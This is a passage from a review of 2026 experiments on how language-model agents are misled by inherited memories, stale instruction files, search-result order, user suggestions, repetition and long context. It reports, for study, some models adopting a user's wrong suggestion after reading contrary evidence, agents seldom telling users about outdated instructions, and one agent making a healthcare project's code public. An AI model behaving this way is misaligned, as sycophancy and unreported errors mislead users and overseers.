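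*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that repeated rewriting does harm. It tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that the model had already solved without any memory. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Given the correct solutions, the model wrote general lessons from the puzzles and updated the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

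A model will tend to score lower when it retries puzzles that were chosen because it had solved them, so part of the drop could be due to chance. A larger comparison avoids most of this problem. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of memory updates.

To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do or see while it updated its memory.

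| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Could rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Could add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Could only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Could only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the full record of past attempts and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The third and fourth rows come close to a paired test of inherited conclusions. In both, the model received the same puzzles in the same order and could only add to its memory, but it was shown its earlier lessons in only one. It scored 20 points lower when it was shown them. Anchoring is a plausible explanation, since a mistaken early lesson could shape later ones. Another is that the model wrote less about a puzzle when an earlier lesson seemed to cover it already.

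A single bad entry in an agent's memory can lower its performance. In an online shopping test, deleting one stored procedure raised an agent's success rate, because the procedure had led it to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything.

More capable models also declined, but not always below their scores without memory. When Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents full control over their own memory, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%.

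### Lessons from a single run

Stored text can also pass on habits that nobody wrote down as rules. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested this with a preference for long answers. A model wrote four answers to each question, and a scoring program with that preference chose one to store. A second agent without the preference read the stored answers before answering its own questions. With an older DeepSeek model, this agent behaved measurably differently from one with a neutral memory. There was no difference with a newer DeepSeek model or in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

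Liu repeated the test with a preference for phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show". This preference also appeared to spread in one early run, but none of 15 controlled runs reproduced the result. Those runs may not have been a fair test. In at least some of them, the candidate answers scored about the same regardless of how many such phrases they contained, so the preference may barely have entered the memory. The length result is also hard to judge, because the stored long answers averaged 298 words and the neutral ones 290.

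*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used a more tightly controlled experiment to test what a model concludes from an outcome that was pure chance. It used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. In one example, the first tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the second in 145 of 240. The agent's previous run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary error. Counting that failure would lower the tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%.

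A model read an account of the failed run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the lesson, the full reliability log and the result of the previous run, and chose a tool. The lesson added no evidence to the log and the result, so it should not have changed the choice.

Averaged over 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from the failure. The rate was 0.4% when the lesson was replaced with an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run. The lesson had this effect only when it came with a report of the failure. When the same lesson came with a report that the last run had succeeded, the rate was 0.2%. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect, perhaps because the log itself contained arguments against that tool.

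Some of these choices may have been reasonable. In the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, the lesson raised the rate by only about 4 points, compared with about 18 points in the other half. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool had just broken. The session also had no information about the source of its notes except that they came from earlier runs, so it might have treated the lesson as reflecting wider experience.

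After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". In three printed examples of lessons that did mislead a model, the advice was to switch tools after an error during a run, but the model in the next session applied it before the run had started, without waiting for an error.

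The instructions for writing lessons may be partly to blame. They came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to reflect on why the run failed and suggest how to prevent it, which assumes there was something to fix. Nakayashiki also tried a single instruction for both outcomes that allowed the model to say nothing needed to change, and the rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. But none of the failures in the experiment came from a broken tool, so it is unknown whether this instruction would make a model slower to learn from a real fault.

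## Experiments with agents that can check the evidence

An agent with search tools can open the source behind a conclusion before relying on it, which most models in the earlier experiments could not do. But every check takes time and adds text to the context, so an agent with hundreds of memories can check only a few. The benefit of having access to sources depends on which ones the agent opens and whether it accepts what it finds there.

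### A prohibition that no longer applied

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, put models in charge of growth at an invented software company. Each model inherited six one-line memories from earlier sessions. One was about a discount that had brought in 31% more new accounts but reduced renewals by 12 points, and it ended by calling the discount unsuitable for repeat use. The other five described successes, such as a shorter set-up process for new customers. Every memory had a link to an archived record. The experiment had two steps:

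1. On day 76, a competitor has launched low prices, and fewer new customers are completing the set-up process. The agent can request the records behind at most two memories, and it names the action it currently intends to take.
2. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again. The agent receives the records and must choose one of five actions, with no further checks.

In half the runs, the archive also held a newer record that lifted the ban. According to this record, the drop in renewals had been an error in the analysis, and the company now approved of discounts as a response to price competition. Nobody had updated the memory. An agent that requested the discount record received the original and the correction together, so one check was enough to find the mistake. The text on day 76 was identical in both halves, so the agent could not tell whether the memory was stale without checking.

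The six models (three from the Claude family and three versions of GPT-5.6) checked the discount record, the evidence behind the prohibition, in 20.1% of runs. Choosing two of the six memories at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the prohibition in the memory with neutral statements, the models checked the record in 66.9% of runs.

In the 150 runs where the prohibition was out of date and the agents chose both checks themselves, they followed the stale memory 116 times (77.3%). All 32 agents that requested the discount record then chose the discount, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not request it. This suggests that agents followed the stale memory because they had not read the correction, rather than because they had read it and kept to the old rule. However, the agents that requested the record may have differed from the rest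 in other ways, such as being more open to a discount from the start.

In another set of runs, Nakayashiki therefore used one of the agent's two checks on the discount record, regardless of what the agent had requested. The agent kept its first choice for the other check.

| Correct decisions | Agent chose both checks | One check went to the discount record |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition withdrawn | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
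| Prohibition still valid | 149 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

The agents read the same number of records in both columns. They nearly always accepted the correction once they had it, so they failed in choosing what to check. The second row rules out that reading about discounts simply made the agents favour them.

The agents might also have treated a record as important just because they hadn't requested it. In a later rerun, Nakayashiki sent some agents an unrequested record about a different memory. These agents made the correct decision in 35 of 150 runs, compared with 24 when the agents chose both checks and 145 when one check went to the discount record. The record's content evidently mattered far more than how it arrived.

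"Correct" here means the action matched the current record. A few agents read the correction and still declined to offer a discount, sometimes for defensible reasons, such as distrusting a single re-analysis that appeared at a convenient moment.

Taking over a check can help diagnose the problem but is not a remedy, because it relied on Nakayashiki knowing which memory was out of date. Anyone who knew that about a real system could correct the memory directly. The experiment shows how many errors an agent could avoid by making better use of the same two checks, but a practical remedy, such as an instruction about what to check, has to work when nobody knows which memory is out of date.

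### Why the agents checked other memories

On day 76, none of the agents that faced a withdrawn prohibition planned to offer a discount. They seemed to treat the question as settled by the memory, and they used their checks on the actions they were considering. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) provides evidence that agents' current plans guide what they check. In one of its experiments, the same six models had a single check and an active plan to simplify the set-up process. They checked a memory supporting that plan in 88.3% of runs and the discount memory in 1.7%. In another experiment, changing the single character that marked which of two plans was active changed how often agents checked the discount memory by 78 percentage points. The preference for checking memories related to the active plan was weaker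 in a group of nine other models, which checked the discount memory in 30.4% of runs without being instructed to.

Checking the memories behind a plan is sensible because a mistake in them would affect what the agent does next. This becomes dangerous when circumstances change and an option the agent had ruled out becomes the best one. By day 79, Nakayashiki's agents had no checks left. Meyer's medical students likewise seldom looked for evidence against the diagnosis they had heard.

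The prompt also gave the agents reasons not to check. It described the inherited memory as "generally reliable" and said they were expected to reason from it. It also said the archive would return the "original experiment record" and did not mention corrections. An agent that took this literally would have expected the discount record to confirm the memory. The agents could have chosen quite differently if the prompt had warned that some memories might be out of date.

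Whether the agents' strategy was bad overall depends on how often prohibitions go out of date, which the experiment does not measure. If 5% of them do, agents that behaved this way would follow an outdated prohibition in about 3.9% of decisions and break a valid one in about 0.6%, for a total error rate of about 4.5%. The two errors may not be equally harmful, since following an outdated rule usually means a missed opportunity, while ignoring a valid one can do damage. Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whether to follow an unverified penicillin allergy label.

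The result held for other models and in another setting. With ten further models, assigning a check to the discount record raised correct decisions from 92 to 247 of 250. In a scenario about choosing a supplier, assigning a check raised them from 36 to 146 of 150. These figures are from the scenario after Nakayashiki corrected an inconsistent deadline in the first version.

The share of runs in which agents overlooked the critical record ranged from 12% for Grok 4.6 to 100% for gpt-oss-120b and Hunyuan HY3. The same model could also behave differently across scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 made its own choices about a stale prohibition in 25 runs per scenario, and it never checked the discount record but always checked the equivalent record about the supplier.

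### What a larger budget changes

In a further run with the original six models, Nakayashiki varied the number of checks. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the agents decided correctly when they used one of their checks on the discount record.

| Checks allowed | Agents checked the discount record | Random choice would reach it | Gain from assigning one check |
|---|---|---|---|
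| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | Not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 |

With four checks, the agents reached the discount record more often than chance would predict, so they were not avoiding it. They seem to have given it low priority, checking it after the memories that mattered more to their plans.

However, four checks is a generous allowance for six memories, and Nakayashiki did not test larger collections. An agent with six hundred memories could not check two thirds of them before each decision. The results suggest that a bigger budget helps when it covers most of the agent's inherited memories, but they don't show how many checks a large memory would need.

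### Search results and unproductive leads

Nakayashiki's agents could get the correction with a single request, but an agent that searches a collection of documents has to find the evidence first. Xiao and Yu (2026) studied this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, using ten models and 1,000 small synthetic worlds. For each world, a program generated fictional people, dates and events, along with 19 to 29 documents about them, typically 17 or 18 words long. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not know the answers from their training. They could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with short previews, and open documents to read them in full. Each task had a fixed limit on the total number of searches and openings.

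One task asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Xiao and Yu changed only which name came first. In tasks like this, putting the wrong name first led nine of the ten models to choose it clearly more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a firm result.

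The order had almost no effect when the models received all five relevant documents in full and did not have to search. Only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable difference, of 7.5 points.

This doesn't prove that searching itself makes models anchor on the first result. The agents could make only three calls, and their first page showed one document for each name. A model that stopped there saw evenly split evidence, so following the order was arbitrary but did not contradict the evidence. Models given all five documents could see a three-to-two majority, so Xiao and Yu treat that version as a reference point, not a matched test. The small increase for GLM-5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model refused to choose either name in 89% of its searches.

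Agents may also inherit a record of unsuccessful work. For one question in another set of worlds, agents had to name the organisation that the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. A trail of four documents led to the answer, while another, through the organising committee, led to a dead end. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a ready-made history of ten steps along the dead-end trail. Others received ten irrelevant steps of about the same length, or no history.

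Qwen3-Next found the productive trail in every run with no history, in 87% of runs with the irrelevant history, and in only 23.5% with the dead-end history. The length of the history therefore explains 13 percentage points of the drop, and its content explains the other 63.5. Seven other models found the productive trail 3.6 to 17.4 points less often with the dead-end history than with the irrelevant one, while MiniMax was unaffected. The dead-end history contained no claim that its trail was a good one, and its ten fruitless steps were, if anything, a reason to try something else.

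Xiao and Yu described such work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's notes, and the description made no detectable difference. So an agent that takes over a task may be as likely to persist with its predecessor's unproductive approach as with one of its own.

### Failing to find, open or accept the evidence

In the third set of worlds, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check it. Three documents supported the suggestion, and three documents by people writing at the time supported the correct answer. Fable 5 again returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison. Of the other nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no measurable accuracy, and the remaining six lost between 15.2 and 43.5 percentage points.

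Xiao and Yu recorded whether a document supporting the correct answer appeared in an agent's search results, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent then answered. Three of the models went wrong at different stages. Each cell of the table gives the figure without a suggestion first, then the figure with the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Contrary document appeared in results | Agent opened one | Agent gave the wrong answer after opening one |
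|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |

GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to find the contrary documents. It included the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. This is a natural way to check a name, but the search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents that contained the name and supported it. A search engine that matched the meaning of the question might have returned documents on both sides, so the tool may have caused part of Luna's loss.

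Qwen3-Next usually had a contrary document in its search results but didn't open it. When it opened one, it rarely gave the wrong answer. MiniMax opened contrary documents nearly as often as before, but gave the suggested answer almost twice as often. Better search results would do little to help MiniMax, because it had usually read the evidence it needed.

Some trust in the user was reasonable. Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points when the user suggested the correct answer and fell by 43.5 points when the suggestion was wrong, so suggestions would improve its accuracy overall if users were right more than about 59% of the time. The experiment can't separate anchoring on a hypothesis from sycophancy. When the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, their accuracy changed much less, between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 9.5. But some of those hypotheses were correct, so the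 two conditions are not directly comparable.

### True memories applied to the wrong task

Checking a source doesn't help when the memory is accurate but irrelevant to the task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories about a user's private life and then asked them to use a tool for a professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The tool has a setting for how carefully to validate the data first, and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose "quick" over "comprehensive".

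The benchmark has 105 such scenarios, which cover five traits (including impatience and thrift) in seven fields (including healthcare and finance). Dabas and colleagues identified the important settings in each scenario and counted how many the models set to a worse value than in runs without memories. The models changed 38% to 83% of these settings for the worse when the memories showed the trait, compared with 5% to 12% when they had neutral memories of similar length.

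Part of the effect came from shared vocabulary. For example, a memory about flying economy class might prime a model to choose an "economy" setting. To test this, the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that no memory shared words with the request or the options. After the swap, the effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

The models appear to have treated a personal preference as an instruction. Researchers can inspect the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, and the memories shifted that activity in the same direction as explicit orders to be hasty or thrifty. When the team shifted it in the opposite direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. These memories contained no conclusion about the task, so the effect is closer to framing than to anchoring on an earlier diagnosis.

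When the researchers stored the same preferences in three common memory systems, the systems often dropped the personal context and kept only a general rule. Provenance might help in those cases, because a link to the original conversation would let an agent see that the user had been talking about novels. But in the main test the memories included that context, and the models still misapplied them.

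The percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. A program rewrote each scenario over four rounds to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and each test involved a single tool call. Dabas and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a worst-case test.

They also used a program to scan 6,062 publicly listed tools for vulnerable settings, and it flagged 608 of them. They then built tests for 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and could produce drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one test, which used a copy of a real tool rather than a live system, a model made a healthcare project's code public instead of private. These results show that real tools have settings that memories could affect, but not how often ordinary users' memories affect them.

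### From invented worlds to real documents and code

In a synthetic world, the researcher knows the right answer and can be sure the model has not memorised it. But a document of 17 words holds little more than a single claim, so an agent that opens one can hardly miss the evidence. The agent also has at most 29 documents to choose from. A hospital record or company archive is far larger, and the relevant sentence may be deep inside a long file.

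Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used about 100,000 real documents. They first asked each model difficult questions without letting it search. In a new conversation, they then replayed the model's wrong answer as its own tentative guess and let it search for evidence. Over 100 questions, replaying the wrong answer raised the share of final answers that repeated the error from 2% to 10% for the open-weight model Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, also open-weight.

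Accuracy changed much less than in the synthetic worlds. Qwen3.5 fell from 29% to 26%, and Nemotron rose from 13% to 19%. Both models usually failed these hard questions even without the old error, so it seems mostly to have replaced other wrong answers. The large losses in Xiao and Yu's experiment may therefore be specific to tasks that an agent would otherwise get right.

Failing to open the evidence was at least as big a problem with real documents. In a smaller test of about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Giving them that passage directly raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with giving them an uninformative passage. Nemotron gained less partly because, in 19 of 51 runs, it had the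 passage but kept searching until it reached its limit without answering.

A larger test without searching also mostly supported the finding that models usually accept evidence once they have it. Four models received passages containing the answer, along with their own earlier wrong answer stated confidently. Compared with receiving the passages alone, three of them lost at most 2 points of accuracy, while Nemotron lost 16.1. All four were open-weight models, so the results do not show how leading commercial models would perform.

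Software repositories let researchers test agents on stale text that wasn't written for an experiment. Many contain an instruction file that programming agents load at the start of every session. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three such files, each with a line that had been correct until developers moved part of the code. They then planted small bugs and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them.

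How often the agents followed the outdated line depended on whether the task led them to it:

- An old command for running tests misled them in 78 of 80 runs, since they tested every fix.
- An old procedure for adding a component misled them in 55 of 80.
- An old location for a piece of code misled them in none of 84, because no task required it.

After using an old path, the agents went on to find the right one in 130 of 133 runs, typically within two calls, and they fixed nearly every bug. The outdated test command led Sonnet to make about two extra calls per run. A less visible risk was that the command sometimes appeared to succeed without running any tests. Sonnet's first check of its finished fix ran no tests in 19 of its 40 runs with that command.

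None of the 732 runs in the experiment ended with a corrected instruction file, so an agent in the next session would read the same error. The agents had no instructions to update the file, but they told the user about the outdated line in only 21 of the 133 runs. Outdated lines are probably common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey that flagged possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories.

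These agents did much better than Nakayashiki's, although their files were just as outdated. The most likely reason is that an agent that uses an outdated path gets an error message, or at least no result. An outdated prohibition, like the stored entry "API X failed", gives no such warning because it keeps the agent from testing whether it still holds.

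## Whether length, position and repetition strengthen the effect

Most of the experiments so far used short texts, whereas a patient's record or an agent's history can be very long. Suppose a model repeats a wrong diagnosis of heart failure more often after reading a 200-page record than a two-page note. The extra pages may have made the evidence against the diagnosis harder to find. The diagnosis may also be on the first page, where the model gives it more weight, or doctors may have copied it into thirty notes, which the model treats as independent opinions.

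Each explanation needs its own control. A researcher can test length by padding the short note with neutral text until it is as long as the record, and position by reordering the same documents. They can test repetition by stating the diagnosis once in one version and many times in another, keeping the total length the same. Real records mix all three, because copying makes a record both longer and more repetitive.

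### Neutral text and competing text

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, put a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. Some texts were padded with neutral material, such as random words. Others were padded with competing sentences in the same form as the key sentence, some of which gave the river a different code. With neutral padding, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, it was right 11% to 21% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

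Rival codes for the same river caused most of the decline. In texts of 2,048 tokens, one rival typically cut Qwen's probability for the original code to about a quarter of its earlier value, and six or more cut it to about a thirtieth. Some of this decline was reasonable, since nothing in the text showed which code was right. A reader who trusted every sentence equally would give the original code a probability of one half with one rival and one seventh with six.

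The way models distribute attention may explain the result. As a model produces each token, it spreads a fixed amount of attention over the text it has read. The share that goes to the evidence is

share = weight of the evidence ÷ total weight of all the text

If the evidence has a weight of 1,000 and a thousand neutral words have a weight of 0.1 each, the evidence gets 1,000/1,100 of the attention, or 91%. Adding two rival sentences that each weigh as much as the evidence reduces its share to 1,000/3,100, or 32%. Across Liu's trials, a measure based on this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while length explained 2% to 8%. This is only a correlation, because Liu did not alter the attention directly.

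An earlier experiment by Du and colleagues suggested that length alone lowers accuracy. They hid the added text from the model's attention but kept the gap it occupied, and accuracy still fell. When Liu did the same, hiding the padding lowered Qwen's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. The artificial gap may therefore have caused much of the drop, so a length control should use text that the model can see. Liu and colleagues did this in their hospital experiment by comparing AI summaries with equal amounts of other visible text.

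Length may matter more in tasks that are much harder than finding a code, such as diagnosing a patient. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, although neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Longer inputs can also lead a model to repeat more of what it reads. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-token sequences in a model's reasoning that matched the input. As the input grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this share rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude. A model that copied an inherited conclusion in this way would add another copy to its own context, but the experiment used mathematics problems and did not test that.

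Models often fail to mention a contradiction even in a short text. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting answers in texts of about 1,000 and 25,000 words. In the short texts, nearly every response gave one answer without mentioning the other. In the long texts, the main change was that some models missed both answers more often. The prompt asked for a name only, but models still failed to mention most contradictions without that instruction.

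### Opinions after long conversations and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a long task, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a potentially unsafe request for ten rounds. In another, a model read political works of up to 80,000 words before answering 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers measured what a model said it believed and how it behaved, for example which tool it chose when each choice implied a political position.

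| Model | Changed stated belief after debate | Changed behaviour after debate | Changed stated belief after reading | Changed behaviour after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |
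| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Models' stated beliefs tended to move towards the politics of the text they had read, which random variation between answers would not produce. But these questions have no agreed right answer, and a model that changes its answers after reading good arguments is not necessarily anchored.

To study length, the researchers had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of four works. Reading more generally produced larger shifts with the two conservative works, but with the two progressive ones a shift usually came early or not at all. The researchers had picked these works because they produced visible changes. Longer extracts also contain more argument, and there was no neutral text of the same length for comparison, so the larger shifts can't be attributed to length.

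The shift also did not depend only on passages about the survey topics. In a smaller test with three conservative works and ten questions, Grok 4's stated beliefs shifted in 90% of cases both before and after the team masked the 200 most relevant sentences for each topic. DeepSeek's rate fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but in a test this small that is a difference of about three answers. Geng and colleagues conclude that a work's general framing matters more than its specific information. However, they chose which sentences to mask by similarity of meaning, so they could have missed relevant arguments made in other terms.

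*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) provides a test with factual answers. All five models tested became more willing to accept certain false claims after reading text that neither stated the claims nor gave evidence about them. The increase ranged from about 4 to 27 percentage points across nine groups of claims. Acceptance of true statements rose 14 points less, but the models already accepted about 89% of those, which left little room for an increase.

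### Changing a history without shortening it

An agent's record of past events can influence it even when the record contains no stated conclusion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play games of up to 500 rounds in which players do well together if they cooperate, but each can gain in the short term by exploiting the others. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Trust Game, for example, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 9.5% when it saw 80.

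The team then kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and the recovery shrank as they left in more of the real rounds. The collapse therefore depended on the content of the history, not on its length alone.

That does not show that the models gave the past too much weight, because eighty rounds of cooperation are good evidence that a partner will cooperate again, and a long record of betrayal is a reason for caution. Adding neutral padding to the last two real rounds would have tested length better, because the invented records removed evidence of betrayal and added evidence of cooperation.

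Reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning harmed Llama-3.3-70B most, the model always cooperated when it answered directly with 80 rounds in view, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. The models' written reasoning often listed past betrayals, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. By contrast, reasoning helped GPT-5 resist the misleading clinician in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues.

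### Where the conclusion appears

In 2023, researchers found that models used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Newer models have largely overcome it when they only have to find one fact. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 could find a single fact anywhere in a text of a million tokens.

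Position can still matter when a model has to reason. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long text and varied the surrounding material. When that material was other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end of a 64,000-token text and 8% of those placed in the middle. Three of four newer models scored within 6 points of their end-of-text result when the problem was in the middle. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end, across the lengths tested.

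Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. Some models had apparently solved the wrong problem, which is different from anchoring on an earlier answer. But a model that mixes up neighbouring problems might also mix up an old assessment with the current one.

Tests that change the order of conflicting evidence address inherited conclusions more directly, but their results disagree. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document supporting their initial answer to a yes-or-no question and one opposing it. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the supporting document came first. Kurfali and Östling, in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, put three incompatible statements in a long document and found that models strongly preferred later ones. In Xiao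 and Yu's experiment, the order of search results mattered, but it had almost no effect once the models had all the documents.

The first diagnosis in a record will therefore not necessarily dominate. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the direction of the effect varied with the model, the length of the text and the task. In one of those studies, position made little difference in realistic document searches, where misleading passages could also appear in the favoured positions.

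### Repetition taken as confirmation

A model might treat a statement copied across several notes as if several people had confirmed it. The models in Huang's study reacted more strongly to notes with more stigmatising sentences, but each added sentence had new content, so the result doesn't show whether models treat repetition as confirmation.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this directly with 13 open-weight models. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, organisation or other subject. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, most models preferred the agency's version. The researchers then added support for the user's version in three ways.

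| Added support for the user's version | New source | Table repeated | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | No | Yes | 30.0 |
| A second user has an identical table | Yes | Yes | 33.9 |
| The second user's name appears above the first user's table | Yes | No | 6.2 |

A second user adds some evidence if they have information of their own, but a copy from the same user adds none. Yet the copy changed the models' preferences almost five times as much as adding a second user's name did. When the table appeared twice, whether one user or two had supplied it made little difference. All 13 models came to prefer the repeated version over the government's. The same double counting would lead a reader to treat five copies of "known heart failure" as five opinions.

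The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the invented facts gave them no other basis for a choice, whereas a model reading a real record could compare a copied diagnosis with test results. But telling the models in the prompt that repetition should not influence them weakened the effect, usually without restoring their original preferences, so unclear instructions do not fully explain the error.

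Repeating a table also makes the text longer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, avoided this by presenting the same 160 words from one document as either a single record or four records of 40 words. Splitting the text made four small models favour the answer it supported by a further 10 to 33 points. The effect went in the same direction in a stricter version that also matched layout and token count. A model may therefore give more weight to an assessment when it is spread over several notes, even if no text has been copied.

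Paraphrased copies can have a similar effect. Naphade gave four models either different documents or reworded copies of one document, all opposing the model's initial answer. The models changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases with different documents and 70% to 77% with reworded copies. For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents worked better when there were only one or two, and copies worked better in larger numbers. On average, the collection had fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so the models may have received more copies than different documents. Copies influenced Llama less when it had already seen evidence for both sides.

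Effects were weaker in other experiments. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed models a claim in five successive social media feeds and asked them to rate its truth from 1 to 7. Ratings were about one point higher than for unseen claims with Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, 0.1 higher with Llama-3.1-8B and no higher with GPT-5-nano. Qwen also rated repeated claims as more important, so its higher truth ratings may reflect a general effect of familiarity. The study compared five exposures with none, so it does not show how much effect a single exposure would have had.

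Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that each further message adds less than the one before. The error is therefore smaller than in the opening table of five notes, where every copy counted in full. In a test that Liu, Zhou and Wang cite, duplicates and paraphrases did little to help models answer correctly, while diverse documents helped a lot. Copies of a false statement may therefore mislead a model even if copies of a true one barely improve its accuracy. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes an AI search system that kept a false claim because several documents repeated it and so appeared to support one another.

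### Full-length patient records

The evidence on complete patient records is limited. None of these experiments took a real record and compared a wrong diagnosis that appears once with the same diagnosis copied through many notes. In their hospital experiment, Liu and colleagues planted each diagnosis in a single passage. A direct test would need at least three versions of a record, all of the same length. The first would have the diagnosis in one note, the second would have it copied into ten notes, and the third would have ten notes by doctors who had each examined the patient and reached the diagnosis independently. A model that weighs evidence correctly should respond about equally to the first two versions and more strongly to the third.

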